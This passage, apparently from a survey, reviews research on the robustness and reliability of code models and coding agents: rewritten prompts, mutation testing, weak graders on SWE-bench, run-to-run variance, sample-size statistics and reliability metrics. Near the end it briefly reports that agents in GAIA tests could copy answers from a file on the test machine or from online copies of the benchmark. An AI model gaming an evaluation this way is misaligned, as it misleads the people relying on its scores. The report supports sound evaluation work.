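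Real models do not behave quite like this, because they solve some problems in almost any wording and never solve others. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of versions from one to ten, the drop grew at first and then began to level off. They recommend five as a compromise between thoroughness and the computation required.

The number of versions also complicates comparisons between transformations. For the CodeGen model in the table, putting the docstring into the past tense left the HumanEval score at 30.5%, while typos lowered it to 18.9%. Typos are probably more harmful, but the model also had five chances to fail with typos and only one with the past tense.

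Faulty rewrites add up in the same way. If one rewrite in ten changes the meaning, and these errors are independent, all five versions of a prompt are valid only 59% of the time. A slight change in meaning doesn't always change the correct program, so the effect may be smaller than this suggests. But a 90% success rate in the human check is still much less reassuring for a worst-case score than for an average.

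A simple control would be to run the original prompt five times and require five successes. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token, so repeated runs would mostly give the same answer. For a model that chooses tokens with some randomness, the control would show how much of the drop occurs without any rewriting.

### Other languages and a less strict rule

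Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, extended ReCode from Python to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and translated a much larger set of unit tests, with an average of more than 700 per problem instead of about seven. They also calculated a second score that requires success on only three of the five versions. These are the results in Java for Magicoder, one of the two strongest models:

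| Altered part | Original | All 5 versions | At least 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 63% | 42% | 56% |
| Function name | 63% | 51% | 62% |
| Syntax | 86% | 57% | 62% |
| Format | 86% | 79% | 83% |

Most of the apparent drop in performance from renaming functions disappears under the less strict rule. But that rule overstates accuracy, since the hypothetical model that solves each version with 90% probability would score 99%. Averaging over all versions would avoid both distortions.

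The syntax score is not comparable with ReCode's because it averages over the six transformations rather than taking the worst case. The average hides a familiar gap between transformations. With dead code, Magicoder solved only 4% of the Java problems in all five versions, compared with 64% to 70% for each of the other syntax changes.

Part of the drop may be due to chance. Rabbi and colleagues describe their decoding as greedy in one place, but they list a temperature of 0.2, which allows some randomness, and explain that identical prompts can still produce different outputs. Some transformations, such as translating a docstring into another language and back, can produce the same prompt all five times. Magicoder's Java score still fell from 63% to 46% under back-translation. Rabbi and colleagues say that identical prompts do not affect the results, but a model must succeed all five times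 to pass, so one whose output varies has five chances to fail on the same text.

They also conclude that Java is the most robust of the three languages and C++ the most fragile. This conclusion fits the four weaker models better than the two stronger ones. With altered docstrings, Magicoder's robust drop was 32% in C++, 33% in Java and 41% in JavaScript. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the other strong model, it was 34% in C++ and 52% in Java. The weaker models solved only 8% to 20% of the 164 C++ problems before the changes, so losing a few produced a large percentage drop.

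### Training models on altered code

Robustness means something different for a model that completes code than for one that labels it. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a team that overlaps with ReCode's, gives the example of a half-written function in which the tester renames the variable `i` to `b`. The correct completion must reflect the new name, so a model that repeats its earlier completion, with `i` in it, produces a broken program. The paper calls such edits context-sensitive, and calls edits that should not affect the completion, such as typos in a docstring, context-free.

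CodeFort is a method for training models to cope with both kinds. The obvious approach is to mix altered programs into the training data. But a language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, so this would also teach it to write typos and dead code. CodeFort therefore leaves some tokens out of the loss:

Loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over every token xᵢ that no context-free edit inserted or changed

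In the rewritten late-fee function, training would reward the model for predicting `v0` in the lines after the `if False` block, because the new name has to stay consistent. The model would read the block itself but would not be rewarded for predicting it.

In each round of training, CodeFort also adds altered copies of the programs instead of replacing some of the originals. Its loss also penalises differences between the model's predictions for the original and altered programs. Because the two can differ in length, CodeFort compares predictions only at tokens the edits did not change.

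This training raised the average robust pass rate of CodeGen models from 14.8% to 21.7%. For changes in syntax, the robust drop fell from 95% to 55%, so the models still lost more than half of their original score. The altered training programs came from ReCode's transformations, and Zhang and colleagues also used ReCode for the evaluation. The gain therefore partly reflects practice on the same kinds of edit, and may be smaller for kinds the models have never seen.

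### Repairing the prompt or the answer

Another option is to clean up the prompt before the model writes any code. Rabbi and colleagues asked Magicoder to correct the spelling and grammar of each altered docstring and then solve the problem again. The table shows the average share of problems whose result changed:

| Language | Failed before the repair, passed after | Passed before the repair, failed after |
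|---|---|---|
| C++ | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Java | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| JavaScript | 11.7% | 4.6% |

The net gain was about two percentage points in C++ and Java and seven in JavaScript. Since the model's output varies between runs, some results would have improved and others worsened even without any repair. Correcting spelling cannot restore meaning lost to a bad synonym.

Checking the answer worked better in a system that translates C programs into Rust, a language designed to prevent many of C's memory errors. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, tested it on 50 C files, 30 of them internal code for car electronics that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The system works in a loop:

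1. The language model translates the C code.
2. The Rust compiler and a tool that looks for common mistakes check the translation.
3. If it passes, a program runs the C and Rust versions on many generated inputs and compares the outputs until a time limit.
4. If either check fails, the system sends the error messages or the differing result back to the model, which tries again.

Weiss and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4. Without feedback, the models' success rates differed widely. Feedback narrowed the gap, both on the original C files and on rewritten versions that behaved the same way. The first round of feedback helped most, raising success by up to 24%. Feedback and repeated runs together raised it by up to 50%. All three models were small or old by the standards of 2025, so stronger models might gain less from feedback.

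The researchers also found that rewriting the C code sometimes improved the system's performance, because different versions led to different translations. This is the reverse of robust pass@k. If a model translates each of five versions correctly with an independent probability of 60%, it gets all five right only 8% of the time but at least one right 99% of the time. One correct translation is enough for a developer who can recognise it. The C-to-Rust system accepts a translation if it finds no difference from the original within the time limit, so it could still accept one that goes wrong on an input it never tried.

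## Faulty programs as tests of code models and of their graders

ReCode's rewrites leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so a robust model should treat the old and new versions alike. But a model can also pass this test by ignoring the code. Suppose a model has to say whether a program matches its description, and it always answers yes. Its answer stays the same when testers rename a variable, but also when they swap a plus sign for a minus. Testers therefore also need to change what the program does and check whether the model's answer changes.

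### Mutation-based consistency testing

Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, built such a test from ordinary mutants:

1. Take a description and a correct program from a code benchmark.
2. Ask the model whether the two match. If it says no, discard the pair.
3. Make mutants of the program.
4. Show the model each mutant with the original description and ask the same question. The model passes if it says that they do not match.

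The mutants serve as test inputs here, so a missed mutant counts against the model, not against a test suite. If the model rejects P mutants and accepts F, then

Score = 100 × P / (P + F)

The late-fee function is described as "free for seven days, then 2 for each further day". If the model accepts the original, rejects three of the four mutants shown earlier, and accepts the one that replaces `>` with `>=`, its score is 100 × 3/4 = 75.

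Li and Shin tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval problems in six programming languages. They drew 100 mutants for each combination of language and operator, 2,400 in all.

| Change | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator | `a + b` becomes `a - b` | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| Literal value | `10` becomes `9` | 20.7 | 84.0 |
| Relational operator | `a < b` becomes `a >= b` | 25.7 | 81.5 |
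| Deleted statement | One line removed | 51.3 | 85.2 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored lowest on Java (27.5 and 77.8). GPT-3.5 scored highest on JavaScript (44.8) and GPT-4 on Python (89.3). Both models are long out of date, but the experiment still shows that the score is hard to interpret.

Equivalent mutants can distort these scores. In the late-fee example, the model scored 75 although all its answers were right, because the mutant with `>=` is equivalent. Li and Shin recommend operators that rarely produce equivalent mutants, but do not report removing those that occurred in their sample. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. If 10% were equivalent, a model that judged every program correctly would score 90, and one that rejected every mutant would score 100.

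A bias towards one answer distorts the score too. Suppose a model outputs "does not match" at random with probability q, regardless of the code. Step 2 discards many pairs, but the model still rejects a share q of the mutants of the remaining programs, so it scores 100q on average. With q = 0.85 it would score about as well as GPT-4. It would also accept only 15% of correct programs, which would reveal the guessing, but Li and Shin do not report this share for either model. It is also unclear how they applied step 2, because both models were tested on the same 2,400 mutants, and two models would rarely accept exactly the same originals.

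This matters most for their last experiment, in which adding one solved example to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's average score from 33.0 to 85.2. Li and Shin conclude that the example improved the model's understanding. But the example showed a faulty program, for which the right answer was "does not match", the same answer expected for every mutant. The model may simply have become more inclined to give that answer.

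A fairer measure averages the share of correct programs a model accepts and the share of faulty programs it rejects. Any model that guesses without using the code scores 50% on average, whichever answer it gives more often.

### Accepting correct patches and rejecting wrong ones

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both shares for current coding agents. An agent reads an issue and writes tests for it, and the researchers run those tests on other agents' patches. The benchmark has 619 tasks, with an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches each. The fourth column of this table averages the second and third. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the tests judged every patch correctly, failed on the unrepaired program, and passed on the developers' own repair (the reference patch).

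| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Average | Fully correct tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 69.4% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 76.3% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 75.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 60.4% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the most wrong patches, but its tests also failed about half of the correct ones. Lu and colleagues rank the agents by the last column, where GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 5 is not statistically significant. That measure is very strict, because an agent fails a task if it misjudges even one of about 134 patches.

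Some of the misjudgments are debatable. The labels "correct" and "incorrect" come from the benchmarks' official tests, which can check behavior that the issue doesn't specify. In a task from the web server Caddy, for example, the issue doesn't specify the order of a list of addresses or whether an empty setting should cause an error. Only the official tests check the order, and only the agent's test requires the error.

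### Mutants written to pass the tests

Weak tests can also make a faulty edit pass as harmless when researchers use them to classify edits. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) defines an edit as semantics-preserving if the edited program still gives the right output on a set of test examples. Replacing `*` with `+` in the late-fee function would count as harmless if the only examples were the fees for 3 and 9 days, and a model that noticed the fault would look fragile.

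Rule-based tools find such gaps only by chance. Kiele and colleagues instead gave a language model a problem from HumanEval or MBPP, its correct solution and its tests, and asked it to add a subtle bug that all the tests would miss. They ran each mutant on those tests, then ran the ones that passed on the much larger test suites from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. A mutant that failed the larger suite was a confirmed fault that the original tests had missed. The table shows the share of confirmed faults among the mutants written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models on this task.

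| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model that sees the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Model that does not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based tool (mutmut) | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Most mutants written without access to the tests failed them immediately. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 Mini, also improved when given the tests, but only from 5.5% to 31.7% on HumanEval.

The rule-based tool had a much lower success rate than Gemini but produced almost as many confirmed faults for HumanEval, with 126 from 2,841 mutants compared with Gemini's 144 from 164 attempts. Gemini depends less on seeing the tests when it can retry. With up to two retries and a report of what went wrong, its success rate reached 83.5% without the tests and 98.2% with them.

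Gemini also wrote 65 mutants that passed the larger suites. One researcher examined them by hand and judged that nine were equivalent, seven exploited ambiguous descriptions, and 49 were real faults. For example, one problem is to count how often a piece of text occurs in a longer one, but even the larger suite has no test with an empty piece of text.

Such mutants may or may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites a finding that mutants written by GPT-4 improved the detection of real faults by nearly 30% over the best rule-based method. The paper describes a system in which two models take turns, one writing mutants and the other writing tests to kill them.

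### SWE-ABS

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used similar mutants to find and fill gaps in the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the repaired lines or depend on them. The model adds tests for any of these lines that no test runs yet.
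3. The model writes up to two mutants of the reference patch for each task. They should be wrong but still pass the original tests.
4. Three language models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch.
5. If a mutant judged to be wrong passes the new tests, the model adds a test to kill it. If a mutant judged to be equivalent fails them, the model loosens the tests responsible.

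In one task, a program that reads data files should treat the word "no" as a missing value, however it is capitalised. A mutant that recognised only "NO" and "no" survived because the tests contained only those two spellings, and adding a test with "No" kills it.

Yu and colleagues then collected 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems at the end of 2025. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), across 251 of the 500 tasks. Resolve rates fell by 14.6 percentage points on average. The leading system, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro moved from second place to first, and another system moved from eighth to second.

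All 30 systems changed rank, but their original scores were within 8.4 points of each other, so small differences were enough to reorder them. Yu and colleagues also retested 29 models that worked only through a command line, whose original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%. None moved more than three places.

Most of the fall in scores did not depend on mutants. The tests from step 1 alone lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and step 2 increased the drop to 11.3. The mutants added the remaining 3.3 points and exposed wrong patches in 53 more tasks.

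### Checking the stronger tests

The method depends on models judging equivalence correctly. If they label an equivalent mutant as wrong, GPT-5 may write a test that rejects correct patches. Yu and colleagues labelled 100 random mutants by hand, and their labels matched the models' on 98%. This agreement is reassuring but hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 100 were equivalent. If only five were, a judge that never labelled any mutant equivalent would have matched the hand labels on 95%. Some mutants are also very easy to judge. In one case, the model's output described a change to how a plotting library draws grid lines, but its patch differed from the reference only in a missing comment.

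The researchers also inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests that depended on details of the reference patch. For example, one reference patch shortened some printed text to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit although the issue did not mention it. The researchers calculated the 14.6-point fall after correcting these tests. Leaving the 53 tasks unchanged gives a fall of 11.2 points.

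Some rejections remain debatable even after the corrections. One task, based on an issue in the web framework Django, is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new test uses a number as the password and rejects 25 patches that do not convert it to text. Yu and colleagues count this as a missed requirement, but their summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords.

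Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, provide a second estimate. Their tool, Probe, found mutants that passed all the original tests in 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Mutants written by GPT-5 mini survived in 76% of tasks and rule-based ones in 10%. The tool writes tests to kill the survivors and also runs each test on harmless rewrites of the reference patch, with renamed variables or a different kind of loop. A test that fails on any of these rewrites depends on how the code is written, so the tool discards it. This and a further check by a language model removed 23% of the candidate tests. The table compares five systems that appear in both studies:

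| System | Original tests | With Probe's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
| TRAE (June 2025) | 75.2% | 66.2% | 58.0% |

Both studies found inflated scores, but they differ on how inflated the scores are and on which of the first two systems is better. SWE-ABS may be too strict, Probe may miss many errors, or both. Li and colleagues examined 66 of the patches that Probe rejected and found only one doubtful rejection. But Probe's tests probably miss many errors. It rejected 329 patches from ten systems, but these included only 14 of the 129 that an older tool, UTBoost, rejected.

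The original tests also reject some correct patches. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required a particular implementation, and 18.8% had tests for behaviour missing from the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The Decoder reports a SWE-bench Pro task whose description specifies one space, while the hidden test requires two.

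METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found far fewer such errors. It asked the projects' maintainers to review 31 patches covering 27 issues, and the grader had wrongly rejected valid patches for only one issue. The results are compatible because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely.

Harder benchmarks do not necessarily have better tests. When Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by 16.5 points on average. They chose only tasks that at least one system had passed, so the fall across the whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

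### How grader errors affect robustness results

A robustness study compares scores on original and altered tasks, and grader errors can affect both. Suppose a share p of a system's patches are correct, and the grader rejects a share s of the correct patches and accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The measured resolve rate is then

Measured rate = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

If s and f are the same for the original and altered tasks, the measured fall is the true fall multiplied by (1 − s − f). The results for TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code give a rough estimate of f. By SWE-ABS's count, 37.8% of its patches were wrong, and the original tests accepted 16.6 of those 37.8 percentage points, so f is about 44%. By Probe's count, the tests accepted 6.4 of 27.6 points, so f is about 23%. If the tests never rejected a correct patch (s = 0), a true fall of 10 points would appear as 5.6 points with SWE-ABS's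 estimate and 7.7 with Probe's.

The grader's error rates may also differ between the original and altered tasks. Suppose 60% of patches are correct on the original tasks and 45% on the altered ones, and the grader accepts 20% of the wrong patches on the original tasks but 40% on the altered ones. The measured success rates are then 68% and 67%, a drop of 1 point instead of 15. The grader could accept more wrong patches on the altered tasks if the altered descriptions led agents to repair only the cases that the tests check.

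A faulty grader can also make a system look fragile when it is not. If a tester renames a function throughout a project but the hidden tests still import the old name, correct patches will fail. And if a system's patches for the original and altered tasks are both wrong but only the first passes, the study will record a false loss of robustness.

Testers can look for these problems before running any agent. They can apply the reference patch and a set of known wrong patches to both versions of a task, adapting names where necessary, and run the tests. The reference patch should pass and the wrong patches should fail in both versions. Any other result points to a fault in the tests or in the alteration.

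## Telling a real effect from chance when agents vary between runs

Even with a perfect grader, one failure after an alteration shows little, because an agent can pass the unaltered task on one run and fail it on another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents vary between runs. They tested three models in two scaffolds, each at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. A combination's best and worst resolve rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

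The variation persisted at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, because rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which token that is. In one Django task, two such runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. One continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, and later put its new code in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole folder, and solved the task.

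Total scores can look stable while many individual results change. The model DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym scaffold, resolved 34.4% of 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If results on different tasks are independent, two runs will give different results on about 2 × 500 × 0.015² = 22.5% of tasks, or about 110, and roughly half of these will go from success to failure. A tester who rewrote all 500 tasks in a way that had no effect on the agent would still see more than 50 failures that the rewriting seemed to cause.

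*CausalOdyssey* (2026), a paper on a system that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, includes a useful control. The researchers removed components that run after the ranking and cannot affect it. The share of the 624 patients whose correct disease ranked first still changed by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, because each rerun produced a new ranking. None of the six differences was statistically significant.

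Variation of this size matters little when models' scores are far apart. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, three complete reruns of two models had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points and did not change the ranking. But the effects that robustness studies look for can be just as small, such as the effect of paraphrasing in *Brittlebench*.

### The number of runs a test needs

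Degradation is the success rate on the original task minus the success rate on the altered version. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs on the original and 80% on the altered version, degradation is 10 percentage points. With a limited number of runs, testers can mistake chance variation for a drop or miss a real one. The calculations below allow a 5% chance of reporting a drop when there is none (a one-sided 5% significance level) and a 10% chance of missing a real drop (90% power).

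Suppose the tester already knows the original rate, p₀, and only has to estimate the altered rate, p₁. The usual approximation for the number of runs is

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 10% error rates. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the top of the fraction is about 1.01 and the bottom is 0.01, so the tester needs about 100 runs.

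Testers rarely know the original rate that precisely. If they have to estimate both rates, the number of runs in each condition is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

Detecting the same fall now takes about 215 runs per condition, or 430 in total. A fall from 60% to 53.3% is the same relative loss, one ninth, but detecting it takes about 930 runs per condition, because the difference in percentage points is smaller and pass-or-fail results vary more when the rate is close to 50%.

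Bjarnason and colleagues make a similar calculation for full benchmark runs, with 80% power. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes nine runs of each, or 4,500 attempts per agent on SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each.

### Pairing by task

Testers can reduce these numbers by running the same tasks in both conditions and comparing the results task by task. Some tasks are so easy or so hard that the agent's result is the same either way, and these add almost nothing to the variation in the difference. With one run per task in each condition, the required number of tasks is about

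n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (c − D²) / D²

Here D is the degradation and c is the share of tasks on which the two results differ. Suppose performance falls from 60% to 53.3% and the results differ on 20% of tasks, with about twice as many losses as gains. The tester then needs about 370 tasks instead of 930 per condition.

Running the same tasks many times is easier than collecting new ones, but the extra runs are not independent evidence about new tasks. If an agent always fails a task because it misuses one library, 100 runs produce 100 failures but reveal only one weakness. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. With m runs of each task, N attempts provide about as much information about new tasks as

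N / [1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation]

attempts at different tasks. The results for DeepSWE-preview imply an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.5. Its ten runs of 500 tasks are therefore worth about 5,000/5.5, or 910, attempts at different tasks. The nine runs that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend can show that two agents differ on these 500 tasks, but they provide much weaker evidence that the difference extends to others.

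*MARO* (2026), a paper on a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports, follows Miller's 2024 advice by comparing results question by question and using clustered standard errors, which account for related results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs from differences between tasks.

### Stopping early

Testers can also save runs by checking the results as they arrive. A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets them do this without inflating the false alarm rate. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every run and stopping at the first significant result would raise that rate far above 5%.

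Suppose an agent is known to succeed on the original task 90% of the time, and the tester wants to know whether an alteration has lowered this to 80%. The tester keeps a running ratio of how probable the results are at 80% to how probable they are at 90%:

1. Start at 1.
2. After each failure, multiply by 0.2/0.1 = 2.
3. After each success, multiply by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.
4. Stop and report a fall if the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18.
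5. Stop and report no fall if it drops to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

Each failure doubles the ratio, so the test continues after four straight failures, when the ratio is 16, and ends after five, when it is 32. Twenty straight successes lower the ratio to 0.095, which also ends the test. Six successes cancel out one failure.

If the true rate is 80% or 90%, the test needs roughly 60 runs on average, compared with about 100 for the fixed design. It needs more if the true rate is about 85%. The test only chooses between the two rates, so a result of "no fall" does not rule out a smaller drop, such as to 87%.

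### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

While pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, a related measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. With n attempts at a task, c of them successful, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the tasks. In the earlier example of 10 attempts with 3 successes, pass@2 was 53%, but pass^2 is only 3/45, or about 7%.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
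|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

One success in several attempts is enough if someone can recognise it, as in the C-to-Rust system, but every mistake matters when an agent issues refunds without supervision. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting how often a system succeeds in all k attempts, because average accuracy does not show whether it is dependable.

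The choice between pass@k and pass^k also affects how harmful an alteration looks. If an alteration lowers the success rate on every task from 90% to 80%, pass@5 stays above 99.9%, while pass^5 falls from 59% to 33%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that testers should measure reliability separately from accuracy. Two agents may both succeed in 80% of runs, but one always fails the same tasks while the other fails unpredictably. Users of the first can give those tasks to people. Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, the researchers propose 12 metrics in four groups:

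| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use similar actions, take them in a similar order, and use similar resources |
| Robustness (3) | How well accuracy holds up under tool faults, changed formats and interfaces, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability (3) | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

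For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With five runs, a task with four successes scores 0.36 and one with three scores 0.04. The preprint's formula mistakenly gave 0 to any task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome. Four readers independently spotted the error, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website by the same researchers.

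The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because some sets of five have far more successes than failures, or the reverse, by chance. Rabanser and colleagues chose the formula to describe the runs they observed, so scores based on different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

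Consistency can also fall when an agent improves. If an agent used to fail a task in all five runs and now succeeds in three, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. The least accurate agent on the tracker (16.7%) has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent with 71.1% accuracy.

### Experiments and findings

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve finding information on the web and in files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

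For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task with typos and abbreviations. The researchers also changed date formats and the names of tool settings, and made tool calls fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its result.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the order was more stable on a different set of 19 tasks. The sequence of tools had a consistency score of 0.87, and most of the variation was in details such as search queries and date formats (0.69).

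Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not reliably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. Most agents scored close to 1 under tool faults and format changes, but rewording lowered some agents' scores more.

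The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the researchers calculate overall reliability, which is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. They report safety separately. A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, criticises the equal weights and questions whether some metrics overlap. The tracker's scores suggest that predictability, at least, is related to accuracy. All six agents with accuracy above 65% score at least 0.79 on predictability, while the other nine score at most 0.74. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and has little room to improve, because the agents already score between 0.84 and 0.99 on it.

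The researchers also discovered that agents in the GAIA tests could find the answers in a file on the test machine or in copies of the benchmark online. An agent that copies answers can look accurate, consistent and robust without solving the tasks, so the researchers closed these routes for the final version.

### The effect of capping robustness at 1

Each robustness score is a ratio with an upper limit:

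R = min(accuracy on altered tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1)

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% and a fall from 60% to 53.3% both score 0.89, but detecting the second takes more than four times as many runs. If accuracy rises after an alteration, the score is 1, just as it is when accuracy doesn't change. Princeton University's *Methodology* page states that a score of 1 "means the perturbation caused no degradation", but it can also mean that the altered tasks were easier or that the agent was lucky.

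Some of the altered tasks were probably easier. In one example from the paper, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out either. Without the cap on the ratio, the researchers could have spotted such cases by looking for values above 1.

The cap also makes random variation look like degradation. Running each of the 26 τ-bench tasks five times gives 130 runs. Suppose every run has an 80% chance of success, with or without the alteration. The uncapped ratio then averages about 1 and typically varies by about 6%. The cap lowers ratios above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged, so the average score is about 0.975 even though the alteration has no effect.

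On Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, seven of 13 agents score 1.00 under tool faults and nine score 1.00 under format changes. The lowest score under faults is 0.81, for an agent with 42.3% accuracy, which means its accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points. With 130 independent runs in each condition, chance alone would give that difference a standard deviation of about 6 points. One result this low among 13 agents is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

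The high scores under faults are also less impressive than they look, because few of the faults reached the agents. The test software selected 20% of calls to fail but then retried each one up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) still failed after the retries. In a run with ten calls, the agent would have an 81% chance of encountering no fault.

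The evidence on rewording is much stronger. On Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* page, scores for reworded tasks range from 0.60 to 0.94, so none of the 12 agents reached the cap. The lowest score corresponds to a fall of about 14 points, from 34.7% to 21%. With 825 independent runs in each condition, chance alone would give a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

Reporting the uncapped difference in points, with a confidence interval that accounts for repeated runs of the same task, would distinguish these cases. An average can still hide changes that cancel out. If an alteration makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the average degradation is zero, and only a task-by-task comparison shows the change.

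## Coding agents in rewritten repositories

ReCode and similar tools rewrite one short function at a time, but coding agents work in whole projects. In 2026 several teams rewrote entire repositories without changing what the code does, then checked whether agents still resolved the same issues. In one study, the share of issues resolved fell by up to almost 27 percentage points, while another found no clear drop.

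### What changes in a whole repository

Suppose the late-fee function belongs to a larger project, in a file called `fees.py`, and a tester renames it `overdue_charge`. Every file that calls the function now needs the new name. Some uses are hard to find, because a program can put a name together while it runs:

```
charge = getattr(fees, kind + "_fee")(days)
```

When `kind` is "late", this line looks up `late_fee`, so it crashes after the renaming. A text search for `late_fee` would not find it.

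Even code that does nothing can change a program's behaviour, because Python programs can inspect themselves. If a function lists its own variables, an unused variable added by a tester will appear in the list. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, also point out that a rewritten loop may rely on Python's built-in function `next` when the project has defined its own function with that name. Such cases are rare, but a single rewritten repository can contain thousands of edits, so a tool that doesn't check for them will probably encounter one.

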